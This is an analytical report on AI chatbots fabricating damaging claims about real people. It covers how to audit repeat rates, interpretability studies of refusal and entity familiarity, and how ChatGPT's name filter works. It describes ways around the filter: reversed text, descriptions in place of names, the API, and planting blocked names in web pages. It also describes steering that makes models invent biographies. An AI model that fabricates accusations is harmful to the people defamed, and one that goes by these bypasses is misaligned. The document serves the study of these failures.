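No known audit from 2025 or 2026 measures how often a current chatbot repeats a damaging claim about a given person. Anyone who attempts one will have to decide how to count refusals, such as the one ChatGPT gave when The Washington Post asked it Volokh's question.

A refusal protects the person concerned, but frequent refusals can hide how often a model repeats an accusation when it does answer. If a model refuses 90 requests out of 100 and makes the same accusation in two of the other ten, the accusation appears in 2 per cent of all responses but 20 per cent of those that describe the person. A small change in wording that gets past the refusal could make the accusation appear far more often.

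### How to measure the repeat rate for people

A proper experiment would choose its subjects before anybody knew what the chatbots write about them. A sample of people who have complained would include too many falsehoods that recur often, for the same reason that the package study included too many stable names. The sample should include well-known people, people with only a few pages about them online, and private people. It should also include whistleblowers, court reporters and others whose names appear next to crimes they did not commit, along with colleagues whose names do not appear that way. Comparing these two groups would test whether Hood and the court reporter Martin Bernklau were unlucky or belong to a group at special risk.

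Private people should take part only if they agree to it. They would also have to check the answers, since often nobody else could tell an invented lawsuit from a real one. The researchers should not publish the accusations with the names attached, because a chatbot might later find them in a search or learn them in training.

Researchers need to ask several fixed questions about each person. They could ask who the person is, giving a job and a town to exclude namesakes, and then ask about an event in the person's career. They should also leave out the name and ask for examples, such as local politicians convicted of fraud. Every question has to start a new conversation with the chatbot's memory switched off, and the researchers should run the whole set both with and without web search. They also need to reword each question, because few people will see a claim that appears only with one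 exact phrasing.

The questions should be asked in two rounds. The first would collect 20 answers to each question to find which false claims occur, and the second would collect 100 new answers to measure how often those claims return. The repeat rate must be calculated from the second round alone, because every listed claim appeared at least once in the first, and counting those appearances would inflate the rate. If a claim appears in none of the 100 new answers, its repeat rate is probably below 3 per cent, since a claim with a 3 per cent rate would be missed less than 5 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰).

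The researchers would then group the answers by meaning, as in semantic entropy, but check each group against the facts. They should group them twice, once by the general accusation and once by its details. Invented results for three councillors show what the counts could reveal:

| Out of 100 answers | First councillor | Second councillor | Third councillor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with any false accusation | 40 | 40 | 2 |
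| Answers with the most common accusation | 38 | 3 | 2 |
| Refusals | 0 | 0 | 90 |

The chatbot repeats one falsehood about the first councillor, so a notice about that claim would cover nearly all the false accusations against her. The second is just as likely to be falsely accused, but a notice about the most common accusation would prevent only 3 of the 40 false accusations. The third looks safe because the chatbot refuses to answer, but that would change if somebody found a wording it doesn't refuse.

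To see whether a claim persists when the model changes, the researchers would have to record the exact version and repeat the questions when the company releases a new one. They could also test whether complaints lead to corrections, which the reported cases left unclear. After the second round, they could notify the company about a random half of the false claims and ask all the questions again. If the claims in both halves disappeared, the likely cause would be a general change to the model. They could report the other half to the company after the test.

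These experiments would be easiest to run through the API, but people mostly see these claims in the consumer product. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) warns in its title against assuming that the two behave alike. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) says that auditing a copy of a chatbot is faster and probably cheaper, but that the copy may not match the original. It recommends comparing the two in a small manual test first and not using the copy to judge anything that the chatbot's safeguards are meant to affect. False accusations against people fall into that category. For a name that ChatGPT blocks, though, the API may be the only way to see what the model would write.

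Testing the consumer product takes time. The 2026 comparison sent at most 150 questions every three hours, or 1,200 a day, to avoid burdening the companies' systems. At that pace, a first round with 200 people, three questions each and 20 answers per question would take ten days for each chatbot. If one question in 20 produced a damaging claim, the second round would add less than three days. Rewordings and the runs with web search would multiply these times. The terms of service may also forbid automated questioning, even for research, though this would not prevent a company from testing its own chatbot.

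## Evidence from inside the models: names that are only half known

Counting answers can show that a false claim repeats, but not why a model makes it about one person and not another. Some researchers have therefore examined what a model computes after the name appears in the question and before the first word of the answer. A model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them in a series of steps called layers. The random step comes only afterwards, when the model picks a word. If two people send the same model the same text, the activations before the first word will be the same, including any faults.

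### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They chose basketball players, films, cities and songs from the open database Wikidata and tested the models on facts about them, such as a player's birthplace. They classed a subject as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

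They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many simpler components, few of which are active at once. For each component, they calculated the difference between how often it was active on known names and how often it was active on unknown ones. Some components responded almost exclusively to one group, and the best of them distinguished known from unknown names for all four types of subject. In the smallest model, one was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

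To test whether these signals affect answers, the researchers changed the activations while the model was working:

x′ = x + αd

Here x is the original list of activations, d is the direction for the signal, and α sets the strength of the change. The researchers asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma 100 questions about unknown subjects. Strengthening the "unknown" signal made it refuse nearly all of them, and removing that signal from the model greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" signal reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player it had otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama.

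The signals also changed how the model used what it had learned. Certain parts of a model, called attention heads, carry the facts linked to a name forward to where the answer begins. They drew more on known names than on unknown ones, and strengthening the "unknown" signal made them draw less even on known names. Asking the model whether it knew somebody was less informative, because it tended to answer "Yes" even for unknown names.

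Ferrando and colleagues discarded every subject about which the model got exactly one fact right, since these fell between their two groups. Their results therefore cover names at either end of the range but not the half-known ones.

### A default refusal and how it fails

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) came closer to the half-known case. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, where they did the work. They built an approximate copy of the model from components that are easier to interpret, called features, and traced which features influenced an answer. They then checked their findings by altering those features in the real model.

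When Haiku was given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport he plays, it responded with an apology, writing that it could find no record of such a sports figure. The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features, which appear to be active by default whenever a user asks Haiku something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. Features linked to Michael Jordan instead activate "known answer" features, which suppress the refusal and let Haiku reply "Basketball".

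This suppression can also happen when the model lacks the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, Haiku responded that it could not name one with confidence.

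| Question | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | "Known answer" strengthened | Haiku named a sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | "Known answer" weakened | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | "Unknown name" activated | No refusal |
| A paper by Batson | "Known answer" strengthened | An invented answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | "Known answer" strongly weakened | Eventually a refusal |

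The third result did not fit the researchers' account, and most of the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. They also chose examples where the method worked, and it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Karpathy error shows that a familiar name can wrongly switch off the refusal, but not how often this happens.

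Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, explains that such errors can occur when Claude "recognizes a name but doesn't know anything else about that person". That doesn't quite describe Karpathy's case, since Haiku's wrong answer was a paper from his own field. Haiku lacked the particular fact the user wanted. How well a model knows a person therefore depends on the question. It may describe a professor's career correctly and still invent a lawsuit when somebody asks about his legal troubles.

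The two accounts also describe the false answer differently, which matters for whether it repeats. According to the summary, the altered model answered "quite consistently" that Batkin plays chess, while the paper calls the choice of sport "seemingly random". Both could be true if the choice of chess was arbitrary but the model gave that answer nearly every time. Neither account reports how many times it did.

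### Why half-known people would be at risk

If Haiku's mechanism is typical, models should respond differently to questions about three kinds of people. A private person's name is unfamiliar, so nothing suppresses the refusal and the model should decline to answer. A celebrity's name suppresses the refusal, but the model has learned many facts about the celebrity and should mostly answer correctly. A local politician may appear in enough text for the name to be familiar, even if that text contains little about the subject of the question. The model would then make up a plausible answer.

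The share of false answers is the chance that the model answers at all, multiplied by the chance that its answer is wrong. Invented figures show why the middle group would be worst off:

| Person | Model answers | Answer is wrong when given | False answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 5% | 98% | 5% |
| Half known | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| Well documented | 99% | 2% | 2% |

The statistical theory used facts seen once in training to estimate how many others were missing, but here the danger arises when a model recognizes a name much better than it knows the facts about the person. Each time someone asked about the half-known politician, the name would suppress the model's refusal and create a risk of a false answer.

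The default refusal helps to explain why a model answers, but the repeat rate also depends on what the model makes up. As with the councillor's supposed convictions, the wrong answers could nearly all make the same claim or each make a different one.

### How well the prediction holds in other models

Newer studies support the link between familiarity and refusal more strongly than the prediction about half-known people. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, altered a familiarity signal in Google's Gemma-4-12B while it answered questions about 42 well-known, 42 obscure and 42 invented Polish athletes. Making the well-known athletes seem unfamiliar raised refusals from 24 to 100 per cent. Making the obscure and invented ones seem familiar cut refusals from 73 per cent to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people it had no information about.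 The "known" signal had a much larger effect in this model than in Gemma 2.

Brzezinka also randomly sampled five answers per athlete. The model refused about 98 per cent of the time when the experiment made the well-known names seem unfamiliar, and about 2 per cent when it made the other names seem familiar, so sampling hardly affected whether the model answered. This is the most direct support for the idea that a half-known person is at risk every time, although the experiment set the familiarity signal artificially and at high strength.

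The unaltered model's results give the prediction less support. The model refused 81 per cent of questions about obscure real athletes and 64 per cent of those about invented ones. If slight familiarity with a name weakened refusal, the model should have refused a smaller share of the questions about real athletes. It refused a larger share, although with only 42 names in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

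Many models also don't refuse reliably when they don't recognise a name. In a larger test of Polish people and cities, Brzezinka found no refusals in 1,600 answers from each of three other models, even though their activations differed between real and invented names. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports a similar split between models that declined when they did not recognise a name and models that always produced a confident biography. Being unknown does not protect a person from false claims by models that always answer. Bielik-11B, a Polish model and one of Brzezinka's three, was right in 6 per cent of its answers about the tenth of subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views and 68 per cent of its answers about the tenth with the most. The most obscure real people and places had the most errors, with no peak among moderately viewed subjects.

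A model that can refuse may not do so by default. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on questions that had no definite answer or didn't include the information needed to answer them. In each model, the parts that push towards an answer acted in earlier layers, and the parts that push towards abstaining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the result. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions. In Haiku, by contrast, refusal is active by default and recognition has to overcome it. The prediction may therefore hold for Claude but not for models that other companies have trained differently. Nobody has published such a study of the ChatGPT models that users were asking about Hood and Turley in 2023.

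### Wrong answers that come from real associations

When a model doesn't know a fact about a person, what it writes instead seems to depend on whether it has learned anything related to them. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked two open models, Llama 3 and Mistral, 12,293 factual questions each. They blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the answer and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next word changed. If the change for a wrong answer was larger than the average for correct ones, they concluded that the model had relied on something it had learned about the subject. For example, a model may associate Barack Obama with Chicago, where he built his career, and wrongly write that he was born there.

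In Llama, 1,406 of the 8,787 wrong answers, or 16 per cent, were associated errors. For these, the model concentrated its probability on a few possible words, much as it did for correct answers. For the other errors, it spread the probability widely. Associated errors should therefore repeat much more often than the others. Consistent with this, Cheang and colleagues found that detection methods which compare several answers to the same question had difficulty distinguishing associated errors from correct answers. Brzezinka's five-answer test fits the general pattern. When a subject that a model mostly got wrong was compared with one it mostly got right, semantic entropy indicated less certainty about the first 76 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Most errors vary more than correct answers do, but associated errors are probably an exception.

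Associated errors were also more common for popular subjects, which complicates the prediction about half-known people. They made up 14 per cent of Llama's answers about the subjects with the most Wikipedia views and 1 per cent of its answers about those with the fewest. In the latter group, 94 per cent of answers were errors without an association. Falsehoods about an obscure person should therefore vary. But page views are a poor guide for someone known mainly for one event. A minor official named in hundreds of articles about a single scandal might have few page views, yet a model might still strongly associate the official's name with the scandal.

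Training a model to refuse questions works less well for associated errors. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that had produced errors without an association. It then refused 82 per cent of new questions of that type, but only 28 per cent of questions that led to associated errors, and 29.5 per cent of questions it had previously answered correctly. Training it on questions that had produced associated errors raised its refusals of such questions only to 33 per cent. A company that trains its chatbot this way may remove many of the falsehoods that vary but leave most of those that repeat.

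### Whistleblowers and court reporters

An article about a crime usually names people besides the offender, such as the witness who reported it or the journalist who covered the trial. The role-confusion hypothesis is that a model may learn to link such a person to the crime without reliably learning their role. When a user asks about that person, the link would make the name familiar enough to suppress a refusal, and the crime would be the most readily available subject. The accusation would be fairly stable because it would come from the same real case each time. Brian Hood and Martin Bernklau are possible examples, but the hypothesis would not explain the false claim that Alexander Hanff had died, since he found no article that hinted at it.

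No known experiment has tested this. The closest evidence is the error in the Obama example, where a model correctly links two things but gets the relationship between them wrong. Mistaking the city where someone worked for their birthplace is similar to mistaking the person who reported a crime for the one who committed it. However, Cheang and colleagues did not test crimes or people's roles in them. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) found that models judged a whistleblower's motives more kindly than people did. The models were reading a scenario, so the result does not show whether they would remember a real person's role correctly.

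There are also reasons to doubt the hypothesis. Articles about a whistleblower normally call him one, so a model trained on many of them should learn the role along with the name. Role confusion is therefore most plausible for people with little coverage. Chatbots may also be more cautious about people than about other subjects. The unaltered Gemma-4 refused 52 to 64 per cent of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3 per cent of questions about cities.

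None of these studies measured damaging claims about the people who complained. Their questions each called for a particular kind of fact, such as a birthplace, a sport or the title of a paper. A neutral question about a mayor does not call for an answer about crime, so a model might get his age or party wrong without accusing him of anything.

Researchers could test role confusion without using real people by training a small model on invented news stories, each with one offender and one whistleblower whose names appear equally often. They would vary the number of stories about each pair. They would ask about every whistleblower many times in separate conversations, and about invented people who appear just as often in stories without a crime. If the model accused the whistleblowers far more often, and usually of the crime they had reported, that would support the hypothesis. Blocking the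 flow of information from the name, as Cheang and colleagues did, would show whether the accusation depended on what the model had learned about that person.

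## How a name filter works and where it fails

A name filter is a rule outside the model that stops or withholds an answer when a listed name appears. It acts on text the model has already generated and doesn't change the numbers that make up the model. If ChatGPT's model learned to link Brian Hood with a prison sentence, the link is stored in those numbers, so a filter can keep a user from reading the falsehood without making the model less likely to produce it.

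### From the model's text to the error message

OpenAI confirmed in its statement about David Mayer that one of its tools could flag a name and keep it out of responses. The company did not explain how the tool worked, so most of the sequence of steps is inferred from what users and reporters saw.

Ars Technica describes ChatGPT as a stack of models and content filters, including a hard-coded filter that can halt the model's output before it reaches the user. "Hard-coded" means programmers wrote the rule into the software, whereas a model learns its behaviour from examples. The model probably starts generating an answer word by word as usual, while a separate program checks the text against a list of names. If the program finds a match, it cuts off the answer, shows the error message and ends the chat.

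The best evidence that the program checks ChatGPT's answers is that ChatGPT failed on questions that didn't contain the blocked name. 404 Media reports that it failed even when users asked it to read "reyam divad" from right to left. ChatGPT also failed on questions to which the answer was Jonathan Zittrain's name. A check of the user's message alone would have let these questions through, because the name could appear only in the answer.

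OpenAI may have checked users' messages as well as ChatGPT's replies. Typing a listed name anywhere in a message caused the error, but ChatGPT usually repeats a name when it answers, so a check of the replies alone could also explain the error. A user could have tested this by putting a listed name in a message and asking ChatGPT to reply with one unrelated word.

The program seems to have looked for the exact full name. ZME Science notes that ChatGPT crashed when it started typing "David Mayer" but not when it typed "David de Rothschild". According to Entrepreneur, users could only regenerate the response after the error, and doing so produced the error again. Regenerating makes the model sample a new answer, but almost any answer to "Tell me about Brian Hood" will contain his name. An answer about a militant's aliases can leave one of them out, which may be why the LessWrong participant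 who asked about the Chechen militant got further on a second attempt.

A company can hold back each stretch of text until the filter has checked it, or show the text immediately and check it in the background, so that the answer appears faster. OpenAI may have used the second method, because users sometimes saw part of an answer before ChatGPT replaced it with the error. If so, a user could briefly read some of the text the filter was supposed to hide.

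### Evidence that the check is outside the model

Ars Technica reported that the names caused no error in OpenAI's API or in the Playground, a site where developers test its models. If OpenAI had trained the model to avoid the names, the model should have avoided them there too. This is strong evidence that the block was separate from the model, but it isn't conclusive, because ChatGPT may have been running a slightly different version from the one reporters reached through the API.

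Zittrain's experience supports the same conclusion. In *The Words That Stop ChatGPT in Its Tracks*, an essay listed in the Berkman Klein Center's *2024-2025 Update* (2025), he described ChatGPT's answers stopping in the middle of a word. A model that has learned to refuse normally does so in whole sentences, like the examples it learned from, but a separate program that interrupts the model can cut the text anywhere.

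Another possible explanation was a glitch token, a chunk of text that is rare in a model's training data and that the model therefore handles erratically. A participant in the LessWrong thread *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer* considered this unlikely. Models usually process a first name and a surname as separate chunks, and "David Mayer" appears too often online to be rare in training data. A glitch token would also have caused trouble in the API if the same model was running there.

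The filter acts after the model, so it changes what users see but not the repeat rate. If a false claim has a repeat rate of p and the filter stops a share c of the answers containing it, users see the claim in p(1 − c) of all answers. If p is 20 per cent and c is 90 per cent, they see it in 2 per cent. In the API c is zero, so users see it in 20 per cent, as ChatGPT's users would if OpenAI lifted the block. OpenAI may also have corrected the model, as it reportedly did for Hood in a newer version, but any resulting drop in p would not be due to the filter.

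### Harmless answers that the filter stops

A filter that compares text with a list of names cannot tell which person a name refers to. Ars Technica said that hundreds if not thousands of people might be called David Mayer, and that a teacher with a pupil of that name could not get ChatGPT to sort a class list. The other pupils' names would go unsorted too.

The theatre historian David Mayer had spent his last years coping with a similar mistake, in which systems treated a shared name as if it identified one person. The Chechen militant who had used his name was on a terrorism watch list, so Mayer had trouble travelling, making payments and receiving academic correspondence, his family told The New York Times. His daughter Catherine said he would almost have enjoyed the ChatGPT episode, because it would have vindicated his efforts to deal with the problem.

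Web pages can also set off the filter. Ars Technica expected ChatGPT's web search to fail on questions about the site's article, which lists the blocked names. A student who asks for a summary of a long page on impeachment might not get one because the page quotes Jonathan Turley once. Outsiders could also trigger the filter on purpose by putting a blocked name in material that ChatGPT processes.

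A name filter blocks true answers about the person who complained as well as false ones. Turley objected that OpenAI had corrected the problem "not by erasing the error but erasing the individuals in question". A user who has read the harassment accusation elsewhere cannot use ChatGPT to check it, because an answer that cleared Turley by name would end in the same error message. The user cannot ask about the block either. When MRC Free Speech America asked ChatGPT whether it was "not allowed to talk about Jonathan Turley", it got the error message again.

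Sometimes the damage is harder to notice. Zittrain found that ChatGPT left him out of a list of the founders of his research centre, although the Berkman Klein Center calls him a co-founder. A filter that only ends answers cannot remove one name from a finished list, so the model may have omitted him. But the filter would still affect which lists users can read. Suppose the model includes Zittrain in eight out of ten lists. The filter stops those eight, so a user who regenerates the answer until it finishes will always get a list that wrongly omits him.

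An unexplained error also invites speculation. 404 Media counted five threads about David Mayer on a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories. Many participants suspected a link to de Rothschild, whose family has long been the target of antisemitic conspiracy theories. The block therefore drew conspiracy theorists' attention to him, though he had not requested the block.

These problems grow as more names are added to the filter. In Techdirt, Masnick called blocking names "hardly sustainable, scalable" or sensible. If one person in 10,000 has a name on the filter's list, the teacher's class list of 30 students has about a 0.3 per cent chance of including a blocked name. If OpenAI filtered enough names to cover one person in 100, the chance would be about 26 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁰).

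### False claims that the filter lets through

The largest known gap in OpenAI's name filter was that it did not cover the API. A company could use the same models to build a research assistant or a tool for checking job applicants, and the filter would not apply. A false claim of a criminal conviction could do more harm in a report on a job applicant than in a casual chat, since an employer might act on it without telling the applicant why.

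OpenAI's filter also had no effect on other companies' chatbots. A reader of Turley's column reported that Google's Gemini had no trouble describing him, and OpenAI's filter would not have stopped Gemini from making up an accusation. A block may not cover all of one company's products either. Meta's voice assistant reportedly repeated a claim about Robby Starbuck after the written version had begun to decline questions about him.

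A ChatGPT filter that looks for an exact full name will probably miss a nickname, an added middle name, a spelling mistake or a name in another alphabet. It will also miss a surname on its own. OpenAI could add these variants to the filter, but each addition would block more harmless text. For example, adding "Hood" by itself would protect Brian Hood in more answers but also block every answer about Robin Hood.

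Descriptions are even harder for a filter to catch. A user might ask about the Australian mayor who once worked for Note Printing Australia, and the model could reply that "he" went to prison. The answer contains no listed name, but anyone who knows Hood would recognise him. One of Turley's readers wrote that ChatGPT would respond to him about the block only when he left out Turley's name.

The filter does better with a question like Eugene Volokh's, which asked for examples of professors accused of harassment. The user doesn't type Turley's name, but the model has to write it to accuse him, and the output check then ends the answer. This protects Turley but not other professors the model might name. If the user asks again and gets five different names, none on the list, the filter will let all five accusations through.

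### A count for a rare name and a common one

An example with invented figures shows how much protection a filter gives and at what cost. Two people complain about a false claim. One has a name that nobody else has, and the other shares a name with many people. In one month, chatbots generate 1,000 answers about each complainant:

- 700 come from ChatGPT and contain the full name.
- 100 come from ChatGPT and use a description or another spelling.
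- 200 come from software built on the API or from other companies' chatbots.

The false claim appears in one answer out of ten in each group. ChatGPT also writes the common name in 9,300 harmless answers about other people. OpenAI then filters both names.

| Answers in one month | Rare name | Common name |
|---|---|---|
| False answers stopped | 70 | 70 |
| False answers let through | 30 | 30 |
| Harmless answers about the complainant stopped | 630 | 630 |
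| Harmless answers about other people stopped | 0 | 9,300 |

The filter stops 70 of the 100 false answers about each complainant. But for every false answer it stops, it also stops nine harmless ones if the name is rare and about 142 if the name is common. The lost answers mostly affect the second complainant's namesakes, who never complained and may not know why ChatGPT fails.

The balance also depends on the repeat rate. If half of the answers about the complainant with the rare name contained the false claim, the filter would stop one harmless answer for each false one, but if one in 100 did, it would stop 99. A filter therefore works best for a rare name and a falsehood that is repeated often. If OpenAI did filter Alexander Hanff's name, his case may have been close to this, because several people reported the same claim about his death. But the filter would also have blocked the mostly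 accurate account of his career that came with the claim.

### What the alternatives would protect

Companies could instead block a single claim, have the model work from checked sources, train it to decline to answer when it is unsure, or change what it has learned. The table shows what each would probably do for someone a chatbot makes false claims about.

| Measure | Repeated falsehood | Varying falsehood | True answers about the person | Software using the API |
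|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name filter | Stopped if the name appears | Stopped if the name appears | Lost | Unprotected |
| Block on one claim | Stopped if the filter recognises it | Mostly missed | Kept | Protected only if the block runs there too |
| Checked sources | Less likely if good sources exist | Less likely if good sources exist | Kept | Depends on the software |
| Declining when unsure | Often missed | Mostly prevented | Some lost | Protected |
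| Editing or removal | Prevented if the change works | May remain or appear | Kept only if the change is precise | Protected |

A filter that blocked only one claim would let ChatGPT describe Hood as a whistleblower but stop it from calling him a convict. The filter would have to compare meanings, since a model can express the same accusation in many ways. It would also have to allow "Hood was never convicted" and "ChatGPT falsely claimed that Hood was convicted", which contain nearly the same words as the falsehood. A list of forbidden phrases cannot do this, so the company would need a second language model to judge each answer, and that model would make mistakes too.

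A false statement about a person can differ only slightly from a true one, as a recent dispute shows. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused Sergii Grybniak of selling crypto tokens without registering the sale and of misleading investors. A court found that he had broken the registration rules but did not decide the fraud allegations, because the facts were in dispute. He then settled without admitting or denying the SEC's allegations. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, reports that he is now suing Google and X over AI answers that said a federal court had found him responsible for fraud. A filter would have to allow "the SEC accused him of fraud" and block "a court found that he committed fraud".

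Grybniak alleges that the false answers continued after he told both companies about them. The post doesn't report whether either company tried to block the claim, so his case is not evidence that such a block fails. Microsoft did try to remove its chatbot's claims about the court reporter Martin Bernklau, but they reportedly came back within days.

Retrieval from checked sources could help with both kinds of falsehood. If a model receives a reliable article about Hood along with the question, it doesn't have to rely on a faulty association from training. But Grybniak's complaint is about this kind of answer, in which a chatbot summarises published documents. The SEC's press release distinguished what the court had decided from what the SEC had only alleged, and the AI answers allegedly did not. So a company also has to check that each sentence of the answer follows from the source. That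 check should catch the reference to a court ruling on fraud, because the documents contain no such ruling.

In another lawsuit, a Utah man named Murray alleges that Google's AI Overview accused him of sex crimes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* (2026) reports that, according to him, the accusations appear nowhere else. If he is right, they could not have come from a search result. He also alleges that strangers confronted him in shops, that clients cancelled contracts, and that the mother of the people who cleaned his home told others in town he was a sex offender. Removing the answer afterward would not reach people who had heard the accusation from her.

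Both cases rest on the plaintiffs' allegations, and a few lawsuits cannot show how often retrieval goes wrong. The Volokh Conspiracy counts Grybniak's claims as the eighth and ninth of this type in US courts, but most people harmed by a chatbot's answer will never sue. Retrieval can also do little for a private person if there are no reliable pages about them. The model then has to answer from its training or respond that it lacks the information.

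Training models to decline when their confidence is low can protect people before anyone complains, including people who have never heard of the false claim about them. Because the training changes the model itself, it works in the API and for every spelling of a name. But models sometimes have high confidence in a falsehood. The model that Cheang and colleagues trained to refuse still answered most of the questions that led to associated errors, the type more likely to repeat.

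If the refusal rates they measured held for all the questions in that study, then by a rough estimate about 2,300 of the model's 8,787 wrong answers would remain. Associated errors would make up about 43 per cent of those, up from 16 per cent before. The model would also withhold about 1,000 of its 3,500 correct answers. A company could truthfully report that its chatbot made about 73 per cent fewer errors, although a much larger share of the remaining errors would be the type most likely to repeat.

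The effect also depends heavily on the model. Three of the models Brzezinka tested never declined, so someone might be safe from invented claims in one company's chatbot but exposed to them in another's.

Changing what the model has learned would address the cause of a repeated falsehood. The simplest way is to remove the relevant pages from the training text and retrain the model. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this is often impossible, since the energy alone can cost several million dollars for a large model. A company cannot spend that on each complaint, though it could leave the pages out when it trains its next model.

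Researchers are also working on machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular training data without a full retraining. According to the same paper, from March 2025, these methods were largely unexplored and not ready for use, and companies could not fit the methods under discussion to existing systems without redesigning their whole model-building process. The first judgement is based on surveys from 2022 and 2023, so it is weak evidence about what companies can do in late 2026.

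Before removing anything, a company has to know what its model has learned about a person. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) covers how to measure this for erasure requests, using publicly available models and entries about people in the Wikidata database. That approach suits a request to remove a true fact, such as a date of birth, but a database is unlikely to contain a made-up accusation. If Hood is right that no website ever called him a convict, there is no false page to remove from the training text. Removing the true pages about the scandal would also remove the fact that he was the whistleblower.

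Removing everything about a person could even replace a repeated falsehood with varying ones. A model that no longer recognised Hood's name might decline to answer, which would protect him. But a model that always answers would have to invent a biography, perhaps a different one each time. Editing a single association, so that the model links Hood with exposing the bribery instead of committing it, avoids this problem if it works. The company would then have to test the edit both with questions that name Hood and with questions about the scandal that don't, because a model might answer "Who is Brian Hood?" correctly and still include him when asked who went to prison over the banknote scandal.

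## Who gets a filter: complaints, law and company choices

Training a model to decline when it is unsure can protect people the company has never heard of, whereas a name filter, a block on one claim or an edit to the model protects only someone the company has singled out. Getting that individual protection usually takes five steps: somebody asks a chatbot about the person and reads the false claim, the person finds out, the person can show that it is false, the person reaches the company, and the company acts. Brian Hood's case went through all five, but most private people probably never find out about the claim.

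### Where people drop out

A person needs a filter only if someone asks a chatbot about them, but whoever asks may never tell them the answer. An employer who reads a false claim that an applicant has a conviction can hire someone else without the applicant ever learning why. Hood and Jonathan Turley heard about the accusations from people around them. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely called the murderer of two of his sons, found out by typing in his own name. noyb (2025), the Austrian privacy organisation that took up his case, describes him as a "regular person" who has never held public office.

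Checking one's own name is unreliable if the repeat rate is low. At a repeat rate of 2 per cent, a woman would have to ask in 35 conversations to have a better than even chance of seeing the claim (1 − 0.98³⁵ = 0.51). OpenAI's removal procedure requires links to particular chats. If she hears of the accusation from a neighbour, she needs a link to the neighbour's chat or has to keep asking until ChatGPT repeats it. If the falsehood varies between chats, she may find only a different accusation to link to.

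She then has to show that the claim is false. This is fairly easy if the chatbot has invented a newspaper article or a court case, because anyone can search for it. It is much harder if the chatbot claims that she lost a job for stealing, because no public register would show that she didn't, and OpenAI cannot investigate the dispute for her.

Complaints from people with common names are also harder to assess. If a chatbot writes that John Smith went to prison for fraud, some John Smith probably did, and the company cannot easily tell whether the answer is false or about somebody else. A court would also ask whom the statement is about. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware judge's opinion on the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google, lists five things a plaintiff must establish under that state's defamation law, including that the statement refers to the plaintiff. Even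 a company that accepts the complaint has more reason to refuse a name filter, because the filter would also block answers about every other John Smith.

People with an audience can reach a company more easily. Starbuck alleges that he tagged Google's corporate accounts and its chief executive in a post on X in December 2023, and that a Google employee contacted him the same day. But according to his complaint, she wrote two months later that she had tried to help without success and had handed in her resignation.

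Invented figures show how these losses multiply. Suppose a chatbot sometimes makes a false accusation against each of 1,000 prominent and 1,000 private people.

| People left after each step | Prominent | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody asks and reads the accusation | 900 | 200 |
| The person finds out | 540 | 20 |
| The person can show that it is false | 486 | 14 |
| The person reaches the company | 389 | 4 |
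| The company acts | 194 | 1 |

The chatbot shows users accusations about 200 private people, and 199 of them get no protection. If the company acted on every complaint it received, it would protect another 195 prominent people but only three more private people. Stricter duties to answer complaints would therefore do little for private people unless those people could also find out what chatbots write about them.

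### What companies do with a complaint

OpenAI at least has a removal form, though it does not promise to grant every request. The Decoder expected the form to limit the damage without solving the problem. One reason may be that the form requires a link to a chat, so it deals only with answers that somebody has already seen and saved.

The lawsuits against Google give some idea of how the company has treated people who complained repeatedly. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Jimmy Keene, whom Google's AI had described as serving a life sentence, says he complained twice in May 2025 and again after 27 June. He alleges that Google privately apologised for an "unknown error" made by its AI, and that false claims about him continued until late September 2026. Starbuck's lawsuit also describes posts, emails and letters to Google's legal department that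 led to no lasting correction.

These are the plaintiffs' own accounts, and people whose complaints Google resolved had no reason to sue, so the cases can't show how often complaints succeed. They suggest that the company may be unable to stop the claim even when it has apologized or an employee wants to help.

### Volokh's argument for blocking after a notice

The best-known account of what could force a company to act comes from Eugene Volokh, the law professor whose question produced the accusation against Turley. His *Large Libel Models* (2023) examines when American libel law makes AI companies liable for what their programs write. He published a draft of the argument on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, as *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*.

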